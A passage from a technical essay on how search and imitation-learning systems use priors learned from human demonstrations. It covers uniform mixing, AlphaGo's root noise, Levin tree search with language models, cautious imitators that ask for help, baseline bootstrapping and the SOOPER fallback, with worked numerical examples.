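The second figure is so much larger because the one-in-a-million action alone raises the weight on the uniform distribution from 5% to over 99.99%. The search then loses the prior's help with the remaining steps.

The comparison changes as the prior gets more steps wrong:

| Steps out of ten where the prior says one in a million | No mixing | 5% at each step | 5% over whole paths |
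|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,240 | 13,200 | 10,800 |
| 1 | 5 billion | 514,000 | 202 million |
| 2 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 210 million |
| 3 | 10²¹ | 780 million | 210 million |

Mixing at each step is better when the prior is mostly right but has a few isolated blind spots, such as an action that a recording device never captured. Mixing over whole paths is better when the prior is either good or useless for a given problem, for example because the demonstrators never faced anything like it. It also guarantees that, at α = 0.05, the bound is at most 1.05 times the bound for the original prior and at most 20 times the bound for a uniform one. At α = 0.5, the bound is at most twice the smaller of the two.

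Mixing at each step can multiply the bound by up to 1/(1 − α)^d, or roughly e^(αd), over a path of d steps, even if the prior was right all along. For 100 steps at α = 5%, that factor is 169. It drops to 46 if there are four actions and the prior was certain of every correct one, because the uniform part also gives each correct action some probability. Mixing over whole paths multiplies the bound by at most about 1.05, regardless of length.

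Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the mixing rate as the path gets longer, so that the prior's weight at step t is (t/(t + 1))^γ. Mixing then lowers the probability of a 100-step path that follows the prior by a factor of at most 101^γ. With γ = 0.5, this factor is about 10, compared with 169 at a fixed rate of 5%. But the uniform distribution's weight at step 100 is only 0.5%, so an action that departs from the prior at that step gets a tenth of the probability it would get at the fixed rate.

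The 2023 version of the algorithm has 0.1% mixing built in at each step, which seems a sensible default for long problems. Solutions to one of its test puzzles, a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, averaged 211 steps. Over that length, 0.1% mixing could lower the probability assigned to a solution by at most a factor of 1.24, compared with about 50,000 for 5% mixing.

#### The Sokoban test

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues tested per-step mixing at 1% on 1,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels. Their prior was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so the test is not direct evidence about human demonstrations. But the network had a familiar bias, because it learned from its successes and solved only the easiest 65% or so of levels in training. It therefore had no experience of finishing a hard level.

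Levin tree search solved all 1,000 levels with or without mixing, but mixing reduced the total number of expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. The reduction came from the hardest levels, while easier ones took slightly more work. Without mixing, two levels took about 3.9 million of the 6.6 million expansions. The evidence for mixing therefore rests on very few levels, although it fits the theory, which predicts that mixing generally adds a little work but avoids a few very long searches. Two methods that sampled random paths also improved with the same mixing, one from 881 levels solved to 895 and the other from 884 to 896.

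A uniform prior on its own solved only 88 levels, with up to 100,000 expansions for each. Random actions were useful mainly as a supplement to a good prior.

### AlphaGo and root noise

AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), is the best-known search with a prior learned from people. Its network trained on human positions predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning produced a stronger network, which won more than 80% of games against the human-trained one when neither used search. Yet the human-trained network worked better as the prior. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. A prior's coverage of promising moves can matter more to a search than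 how well the prior plays on its own.

In the second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37, which commentators at first took for a mistake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo beat in 2015, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it.

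Search could still find the move because the exploration bonus of an untried move grows with the square root of the total visits to the position. If c = 1 in the formula given earlier and an untried move needs a bonus of 0.1 before the search tries it, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs a million visits to the position. Mixing in 25% of a uniform distribution over the roughly 325 points still empty at that stage raises the prior to about 0.00084, and the search would then try the move after some 14,000 visits. The number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so even modest mixing reduces it greatly. With a prior of exactly zero, the bonus would stay at zero however long the search ran.

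Two games later, Lee played Move 78, which Google DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000, and won. A search that assigns a reply such a low probability will spend few simulations on it. This may be why AlphaGo played badly afterwards, though the figure alone doesn't prove it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which used no human games and started from random play but still mixed noise into its prior. Before each search in self-play, it replaced the prior P at the root (the current position) with 0.75 · P + 0.25 · η, where η is random noise from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. With this noise, any move can be tried, and the search can still overrule bad moves.

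The noise is uniform on average, but in any one search most of it goes to a few moves. With 325 moves available, it is about as concentrated as if ten moves shared it equally. A move that receives a tenth of the noise gains 0.025 in prior probability. In a search of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used in training, its bonus can reach 1, compared with 0.004 for a prior of 1 in 10,000. Spreading the noise evenly would give every move a bonus too small to matter. Over 4.9 million games of self-play, nearly every kind of move receives a large share of the noise at some point.

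This suits a program that will play millions of games and learn from them. It suits a single important decision less well, because the neglected move may get no noise at all. It also doesn't help with an unlikely reply further down the tree. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* gives the same rule for AlphaZero, a later program that also plays chess, with a noise weight of 0.25 at the root and zero at every other position.

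*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that root noise also does not guarantee that the search improves on the prior. It proposes sampling actions without replacement, so that no action is drawn twice. In the ten-action example, five draws with replacement include B 0.5% of the time. Five draws without replacement include it about 5% of the time, and ten always include it. For a short list of actions, sampling without replacement achieves much of what mixing does, but it cannot draw an action whose prior probability is zero.

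Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. The human prior was useful only as a starting point. However, Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an indisputable winner, and discarding the human data is rarely an option for a system that has none of these.

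### Search with language models

Language models now serve as priors in similar searches. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof proves formal mathematical statements by combining language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search.

In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied Levin tree search directly to language models. Each action is a "thought", a short piece of text such as one step in a proof, and the model's probability for that text is the prior. They compared it with a guided depth-first search, which goes as deep as it can down the branch that looks best, so a wrong early choice wastes a lot of search. They set the budgets so that the depth-first search could always finish.

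| Task | Model | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical proofs (PrOntoQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Logical proofs (PrOntoQA) | Qwen 2 7B | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Stacking blocks, four steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Sorting five numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well in every setting in this comparison, although all the models were small and old by 2026 standards.

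The guarantee is weaker here than in Sokoban. A model can write far too many thoughts to list, so the search samples up to three at each point, choosing every token from the model's 50 most probable. The bound then covers only solutions whose thoughts were all sampled. If the right thought has a probability of 0.001, there is a 0.3% chance that it is among the three, and otherwise it isn't in the tree. Pendurkar and Sharon add about 10⁻¹⁴ to each probability, but only to prevent division by zero, and this doesn't add unsampled thoughts to the tree.

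Mixing in a uniform distribution over tokens at each step would not fix this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and α = 1%, each token would have a probability of at least one in 10 million, which is too low to help. A thought of 20 tokens would also have an 18% chance of containing at least one token picked at random, and a random token usually ruins a sentence.

The more common way to get variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's distribution. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. In the ten-action example, B's probability would rise to 1.7%, more than with 10% mixing. But A's would fall from 90% to 51%, because raising the temperature doesn't limit each action's loss to a fraction α of its probability, as mixing does. It also leaves actions with zero probability at zero. Pendurkar and Sharon argue that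 a higher temperature tends to lengthen the search when the model already gives the right path a high probability, because it lowers that probability.

### What counts as uniform

A uniform distribution isn't neutral, because it depends on how developers have listed the actions. Suppose they divide one of the eight minor actions into 91 variants that differ in some trivial way, so that there are 100 actions instead of ten. With α = 0.1, B's guaranteed minimum drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the variants together get 0.091, even though nothing about the world has changed.

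Continuous actions have the same problem. If software picks a robot arm's speed uniformly between 0 and 2 metres per second, the arm will exceed 1 metre per second half of the time. If the software instead picks the square of the speed uniformly, which is the same as choosing kinetic energy uniformly, the arm will exceed that speed 75% of the time and be considerably more likely to break something.

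Pendurkar and Sharon warn about a related mistake in language-model search. Suppose the three thoughts sampled at one point in the tree each have a probability of 0.001. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 would raise each to one third, making those thoughts look better than a thought elsewhere in the tree with a true probability of 0.3. Mixing in a uniform distribution over just the sampled thoughts would inflate their probabilities in much the same way.

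The choice of action list is itself a prior, and it can carry the designers' biases just as demonstrations carry the demonstrators'. Grouping equivalent actions before mixing helps, but someone has to decide which actions are equivalent.

### Long sequences

Mixing gives every action a minimum probability, but these minimums multiply across the steps of a plan, so a plan with several neglected actions remains unlikely. If a good plan needs five actions that are each as neglected as B, mixing at α = 0.1 raises its probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 150,000 times higher, but best-of-N would still need 6.5 billion draws on average to find the plan. Under the KL penalty, the reward advantage the plan needs falls from 3.4 to 2.2, which is still impossible if rewards can't exceed 1.

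Breaking the problem into parts helps much more than increasing α. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, developed a version of Levin tree search that in effect starts a new search from every point it reaches and divides its effort among these searches. A component called the rerooter sets each search's share. If the original search takes T steps, the new one can take as few as about q·T^(1/q) steps with q well-placed starting points.

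For example, if a path has two halves that each take a million expansions to find, a search for the whole path takes on the order of a million times a million expansions. A search that identifies the halfway point takes about two million. The number of expansions depends on how reliably the rerooter identifies progress. If a thousand points look equally promising and only one leads to the goal, the search has to divide its effort among all of them. Splitting the path also doesn't make any single action more likely, so a step with a probability of one in a million still needs mixing or better data.

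### Random actions that do harm

So far, we have assumed that trying a bad action only wastes time. That is true in Sokoban, where the search happens inside a computer. If a system carries out the random actions, a bad one could also do harm, so the tradeoff is different.

Suppose a robot mixes in 1% random actions, a task takes 100 steps, and one action in 20 is catastrophic at every step. The demonstrators never chose it and the prior gives it zero. The chance of taking it at any one step is 0.01/20 = 0.0005, and over the whole task it is

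1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The mixing creates all of this risk, which rises to 99.3% over 10,000 steps. Keeping it at about 0.1% per 100-step task would require an α of 0.02%. A good action that the demonstrators overlooked would then have a probability of one in 100,000, which is too low for a robot to rely on finding it by chance.

If the developers knew which action was catastrophic, they could solve the problem by excluding it from the uniform distribution. But they relied on demonstrations to avoid having to list everything that might go wrong.

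Random actions can also do harm even if no single one is catastrophic. With a 1% chance of a random action at each step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the robot can't recover from unfamiliar positions, one may be enough to spoil the rest of the attempt. Executing random actions does provide information, which is why bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and observing the rewards, often include uniform exploration.

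Developers can avoid most of this drawback by mixing the uniform distribution into the prior but not into the executed policy. AlphaGo Zero's designers treated these as separate choices. In the 2018 forum thread *Alphazero news*, team member matthewlai lists two sources of variety in DeepMind's program. The program adds noise to the prior at the root, and it randomly samples the move to play according to how often the search visited each one. The open-source chess engine Lc0 likewise has separate temperature settings for the prior and for the move it plays, according to *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*.

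With mixing only in the prior, a random action is just a candidate. The system carries it out only if the search, the verifier or the reward prefers it. Safety then depends on that judgement. Take the catastrophic action above, with a mixed prior probability of 0.0005, and compare one decision under three arrangements:

- The system executes the mixed policy: it takes the action 0.05% of the time.
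- Best of 1,000 draws with a scorer that recognises the danger: it never takes the action, provided there is a safe candidate.
- Best of 1,000 draws with a scorer that wrongly ranks the action first: it takes the action 39% of the time.

If the scorer is faulty, mixing the prior with a uniform distribution can be far more dangerous than acting at random. The original prior gave the dangerous action zero probability, which would have protected the system from the scorer's mistake.

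The other safeguards weaken in the same way. A quantilizer built on the original prior could never take the catastrophic action, but with the mixed prior and q = 0.01, it could do so up to 5% of the time. Under the original prior, any finite KL budget ruled out the action. A policy that always takes it is now only ln(2,000), or 7.6 nats, from the mixed prior, so a budget of 10 nats allows it.

Uniform mixing therefore works well when search uses a reliable simulator, or a scorer that developers have reason to trust on actions people never take. Without either, α has to be so small that mixing adds little probability to the good actions. Mixing also adds as much randomness in a situation with a thousand consistent demonstrations as in one with none.

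## Falling back on a conservative policy or a human

Uniform mixing adds random actions even where a random action could do harm. With a conservative fallback, the system acts on its own only where it has good evidence, and otherwise hands the decision to a person, the policy already in use, or a policy that developers have reason to think is safe. The hard part is detecting when the system needs help. The triggers in this section respond to disagreement between models, a lack of data or a high predicted cost, but a mistake that all the demonstrators make may cause none of these.

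### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator for tasks that can't be restarted. For example, a sales representative who offends a client can't begin the relationship again. Earlier theory assumed that the task starts afresh after each episode, even one that ends in a failure such as a car crash.

The imitator starts with a collection of possible models of the demonstrator's policy and a weight for each one. At each step, it does the following:

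1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model is plausible if its weight is at least τ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. (The paper calls this threshold α, but it has nothing to do with the mixing weight.)
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
3. These probabilities add up to at most 1. With whatever probability remains, it asks the demonstrator to choose.
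4. If the demonstrator chose, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the chosen action, and rescales the weights.

Suppose three models are plausible and there are three actions:

| | x | y | z | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

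An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models with equal weights would take x 17% of the time. If model 3 is correct, neither people nor the cautious imitator ever take x. If model 2 is correct, people take x 20% of the time, but with the cautious imitator x happens only when it asks and the person picks x, which is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. So disputed actions happen less often than they should while the cautious imitator is still learning.

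The result depends on the threshold τ. Suppose the models' weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With τ = 0.01, all three are plausible. With τ = 0.1, model 3 drops out because its weight is below 0.1. The imitator then takes action x 20% of the time without asking, which is a serious error if model 3 was the correct one.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the correct model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − τ/w, where w is its initial weight. While it stays plausible, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives that action. Including the times when the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always chose, where θ is the current probability of asking.

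They also limit how often the imitator asks. With K actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

K · τ⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, but it can still ask infinitely many times. For example, if θ falls as 1/√t, where t is the step number, the cubes add up to about 2.6. The imitator would then ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and only about once every thousand steps by the end of them.

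In their toy test, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each booking, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three clients and four features, that makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client leaves if the bookings show clearly that somebody is using the wrong probabilities.

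Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Three steps in eight involve a booking, so it asked on about 4% of the steps where there was something to decide. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models' probabilities for one combination of features for the second client ranged from 11% to 44%. The best-supported model gave it 22%, and the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

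With 17 actions, τ = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the formula gives a far worse limit on the sum of cubes, about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step of any real task. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on τ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

Their last theorem concerns bad events that depend on a whole sequence of actions. If such an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator is in control, it stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. But with the toy test's settings, the limit on the event's probability under the imitator drops below 100% only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind can exist without restarts, but it doesn't help calculate the risk from a particular system.

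The theorems need several assumptions:

- The correct model of the demonstrator is in the collection. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic.
- Developers choose τ well below w, although they don't know w.
- A demonstrator is always available.
- For the results about whole sequences of events, the world responds in the same way whoever chose the action.

The second assumption is easier to meet if the demonstrator acts alone for a while first. If half the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the correct model. The correct model gains weight much more slowly when the wrong models behave almost identically to it.

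### A KL limit that also covers the people

Staying close to an ordinary imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that the cautious imitator fixes this. Let ν(a) be the probability it gives to action a, without counting requests for help. As long as the correct model is plausible, ν(a) is at most π_D(a) for every action. Therefore

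ln(π(a) / ν(a)) ≥ ln(π(a) / π_D(a))

Averaging both sides over the actions that π takes gives KL(π, ν) ≥ KL(π, π_D). Any policy within b nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrators.

In the three-model example, a policy that always takes x is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, from the equally weighted average of the models. A budget of 2 nats would therefore allow it, even if model 3 is correct and people never take x. The cautious imitator gives x zero probability, so no finite budget measured from the imitator would allow x.

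This protects against actions that the demonstrators never take, but much less against actions they take rarely. Even with a perfect copy of the demonstrators, a KL budget of 10 nats can make a one-in-a-million event the usual outcome. If one operator in the records once did something terrible, the cautious imitator might well still give that action some probability.

The new limit can also be too strict for any policy to meet. In the example, the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7, so every policy is at least ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats away from it. If the models disagreed that much for 100 steps, even the closest policy would be 36 nats away in total. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser refuse to choose, and recommend that it ask a person when one is available.

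#### Why it was hard to build

The proof needs every plausible model of the demonstrator, and a neural network trained in the usual way provides only one. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that how to approximate the cautious imitator with a reasonable amount of computation was an open question. They therefore could not test their proposal, and they called for a major industry effort to build such a model.

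The obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

Their caution seems right. Suppose each network has a 20% chance of learning that the demonstrator would never take x. With five independent networks, the chance that none learns it is still 33%. Networks with the same design and training data are not independent, so the true chance could be close to 80%.

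Researchers had already used simpler versions without the guarantee. The 2021 paper describes two of them. The method by Menda and colleagues (2019) hands control to the demonstrator when an ensemble's predictions differ enough, and the one by Zhang and Cho (2017) does so when the predicted error passes a threshold. Hoque and colleagues (2021) added a second, lower threshold for handing control back. This required more help in total but interrupted people less often, which they may find easier. All of these experiments used tasks that restart.

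### Copying the existing policy where data are few

When no one is available to answer questions, a system can fall back on the policy that was running before. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed a method for improving a policy without trying anything out, using a fixed set of records that include the reward after each action. The method aims to avoid replacing the policy already in use, called the baseline, with something worse.

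The rule counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It adds up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions and gives the total to whichever of them has the highest estimated value. A relaxed version lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely tried action, but not increase it. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions:

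| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under the strict rule and 3.2 under the relaxed one. Action 4 looks best, but both rules leave it at 0.2 because its estimate may be wrong.

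In our ten-action example, this rule would keep B at 0.001 however good its one recorded result was. The harmful action is one of the eight minor actions, which have about 12 records each. With a threshold of 20, it can't rise above its original 1.2%. With a threshold of 10, it counts as well tested, and if the flawed reward ranks it above A, it gets 99.9% of the probability. The rule protects against estimates based on too little data, but not against a reward that is wrong every time.

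#### The guarantee and the tests

The strict rule comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance falls short of the baseline's by at most

4·V·H·√((2/N)·ln(2·S·K·2^S / δ)) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

N is the threshold, S is the number of situations, K is the number of actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and H is roughly how many steps ahead the system looks.

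Laroche and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, V = 1 and H = 20. At N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, but performance in this task is always between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records per action in each situation, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

In the grid, the agent moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Laroche and colleagues generated a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times, then averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly on this measure, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky result could make such an action look excellent. The relaxed rule stayed above the baseline throughout, while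 the strict rule fell slightly below it only with a low threshold and ten recorded runs. The relaxed rule was usually the safer of the two, although it has no guarantee.

They then varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated tasks with 50 situations, which showed that a fallback is only worth copying if it is fairly good. When the baseline was very good, only the two copying rules were acceptably safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was bad, ordinary reinforcement learning was both safe and better on average, and the copying rules were too cautious until they had more data.

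An experiment with a simulated helicopter replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the records contained. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, performed much worse on average than the baseline. With the copying rule added, average performance was better than the baseline at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst 10% of runs also improved on the baseline at thresholds of 8 or more.

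Two follow-up papers relaxed the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on change that depends on how uncertain the estimates are. This lets the policy take some risk on uncertain actions while keeping a guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addressed the case where the baseline's probabilities are unknown, which is common when people made the decisions, as in drug trials or crop management. It estimates the baseline from the records and still proves a guarantee relative to the true one. In the paper's experiments, this performed almost as well as using the known baseline.

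An estimated baseline is very similar to an action prior cloned from demonstrations. The guarantee is then that the system will do about as well as the demonstrators, which is reassuring only if they did well.

### Handing control to a safe prior

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the prior as a fallback policy. Its method, SOOPER, lets a robot keep learning in the real world, where it can discover actions missing from the records. The robot starts with a cautious prior, which developers can train in a simulator or from earlier data. Unsafe events incur a cost, which is separate from the reward, and each episode has a budget for its total expected cost.

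Before each action, the system adds up two figures:

- the cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the prior

If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior chooses.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and the new policy proposes a shortcut. A learned model of the robot's surroundings predicts a further cost of 3, and the system adds 4 because the model is uncertain about the shortcut. The total is 11, so the prior takes over. After more experience nearby, the uncertainty charge might fall to 2. The total is then 9, and the robot can try the shortcut. (For simplicity, this leaves out the discount that the method applies to later costs.)

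SOOPER trains the new policy in runs simulated with the learned model. A run ends where the prior would take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from there. Avoiding a handover therefore benefits the policy only if it can get more reward by itself. The policy also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states reduce the uncertainty penalty and widen the range of permitted actions.

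#### What Wendl and colleagues prove

Their first theorem is that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the early ones. The second is that the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with having the best safe policy from the start, is at most of the order of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's surroundings. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which holds only if the surroundings are fairly regular.

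The most important assumption is that the prior already meets the safety requirement. The proofs also assume smooth physics and a model whose stated uncertainty is reliable. The budget limits expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. If a disaster has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 10, a 1% chance of disaster is allowed. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits for particular situations, and learning without restarts, to future work.

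#### The experiments

In five simulated tasks, the prior was trained with slightly wrong physics, and training then continued with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and did at least as well on each as every other method that also stayed within the limit. It also worked when the system saw only camera images, and when the prior came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

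They also tested a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Faster collisions counted more towards a safety limit. Across five training runs, the car ended up with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. They repeated the test with a prior trained on about ten minutes of driving data, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

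Another experiment compared falling back on a learned prior with braking. A simulated robot had learned to reach a target, and the researchers then halved the target's size. SAILR, an earlier method that braked whenever it detected danger, stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which fell back on the old policy. When the new policy started from scratch, neither method learned the task within 200 episodes. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the prior as a starting point as well as a fallback.

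These results are the most practical evidence for any of the three designs. But developers trained the priors in simulators or on logged data and deliberately made them cautious. The experiments don't test a prior copied from people who were all wrong about what was safe.

### When every demonstrator makes the same mistake

If the cautious imitator learned from thousands of games by the Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity, every plausible model would soon predict the same late correction. The lowest and highest probabilities the models assigned to each action would then be almost the same, so the chance of the imitator asking for help would fall towards zero, and it would crash without warning. It would still be working exactly as designed, because it is meant to do what the demonstrators would have done.

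Asking more often would not help here, because the person who answers also misjudges gravity. In the siren example, a person in the car could help, because they can hear the siren, but the system again stops asking. The records contain no sound, so all the plausible models eventually assign braking a probability of 5%, whether or not there is a siren. Cohen and colleagues' theory assumes that the recorded history contains everything the demonstrator's choices depend on, apart from chance.

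Copying the baseline only where examples are scarce can still correct some shared mistakes. If people choose a bad action 95% of the time and a better one 5% of the time, 1,000 records contain about 50 examples of the better action. That exceeds a threshold of 20, so the new policy can switch to the better action entirely. If people choose the better action only 0.3% of the time, there are about three examples, and the new policy keeps choosing it 0.3% of the time. The method can therefore correct a common error only if enough people avoided it. It also needs a reward that distinguishes the better action from the bad one. If the same people scored the results, their scores may contain the same mistake.

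SOOPER's cost signal gives it a better chance of detecting a bad prior, because the cost of hitting a tyre doesn't depend on what the demonstrators believed. But SOOPER can detect a bad prior and still fall back on it. Suppose the budget is 10 and the prior, copied from careless drivers, really costs 15 per episode. Even if the system learns this quite accurately, taking nearly any proposed action and then following the prior will appear to cost more than 10. The rule can only choose between the proposed action and the prior, so the prior will take over almost all the time and the car will incur a cost of about 15.

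Even detection fails if the cost signal omits the same things the demonstrators overlook. For example, drivers who all ignore cyclists might design a cost that counts only collisions with cars.

Training more models on the same records doesn't solve any of these problems. A fallback protects against shared bias only if it contains information that the demonstrators lacked. That information might be an engineer's calculation of the fuel needed for a safe landing, a physical limit on speed, or advice from people with different training. A simple braking rule may be worse than a learned prior at most tasks, as it was in the target experiment, but it doesn't copy the drivers' mistakes. A system could keep both advantages by using the learned prior for ordinary handovers and the independent rule when the prior looks unsafe.

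Developers can also send a small random share of decisions for review, whether or not the system is uncertain. If the system is confidently wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 100 decisions has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of these errors. The reviewers still have to be able to recognise it.

### When refusing to act is harmful

Stopping has consequences too. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any situation. Stopping comes close to that for a slow robot on an empty floor, but not for a car in the fast lane or a robot arm holding a pan of boiling water over someone.

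Suppose the system would choose wrongly with probability p, the person would choose wrongly with probability p_h, and a wrong choice costs L. Asking is worthwhile if

(p − p_h) · L > cost of waiting for an answer

Suppose the system errs 5% of the time (p), the person errs 1% of the time (p_h), and a mistake causes a loss of 100 (L). Asking the person is then worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 4. If the person makes the same mistakes as the system, asking prevents none of them and only adds delay.

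The cautious imitator doesn't make this calculation. Its chance of asking depends on how far the models disagree, regardless of the stakes, so it may ask about a trivial choice, such as a restaurant, or delay an urgent one, such as how to avoid an approaching lorry. It could also ask for too much help. If a company's systems made 10,000 decisions a day and asked about 4% of them, as in the travel-agency test, people would have to answer 400 requests. At two minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work. Requests would probably also arrive in bursts, because something new, such as a snowstorm, would be unfamiliar to many systems at once.

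SOOPER usually avoids the problem of stopping, because its prior is a complete policy that can carry on with the task slowly. The handover must happen while the prior can still keep the cost within the budget. The trigger estimates the cost of following the prior, but it doesn't compare the available options. Suppose a vehicle is on a level crossing and the budget is 10. Driving off the crossing and then following the prior would cost 12, while following the prior immediately would cost 50, because it brakes whenever it is unsure. Since 12 is over the budget, the trigger hands control to the prior, and the vehicle brakes on the crossing. A prior that was safe in every situation would never do this, but one learned from drivers who had never used a level crossing might.

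Developers therefore have to decide how bad it is to do nothing. Cohen and colleagues leave this choice open for an optimiser that can refuse to act. If plans are valued between 0 and 1, giving an unfinished plan a value of 0 would treat stopping as no better than the worst possible outcome, which would encourage the optimiser to act whenever its KL limit allows. With a value of 0.5, the optimiser would stop rather than follow a plan with an expected value below 0.5. This would suit a robot that can safely wait for help, but on the level crossing the right value for stopping would be close to 0.

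## Learning from feedback how far to trust the demonstrations

A system that sees the results of its own actions can start from human demonstrations and correct what it learned from them as results come in, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how far to trust them. But if it treats the demonstrations and its own results alike, it may correct a small error so slowly that it would have done better without the demonstrations.

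### A small error that takes a very long time to correct

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, describe a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and pays a cost each time. An expert has labelled the costs in advance, but ranked the options the wrong way round:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels | 0.5 | 0.5 + Δ/2 |
| Actual cost | 0.5 | 0.5 − Δ/2 |

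The learner uses a standard bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). For each option, it averages all the costs it has seen, old and new, and subtracts 2·√(ln t / n) to allow for uncertainty, where t is the current round and n is the number of observations of that option. It then takes the option with the lower result, so having fewer observations makes an option more likely to be chosen.

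After m labels, option 2 looks worse by Δ/2. The learner can't try it until the allowance is at least that large:

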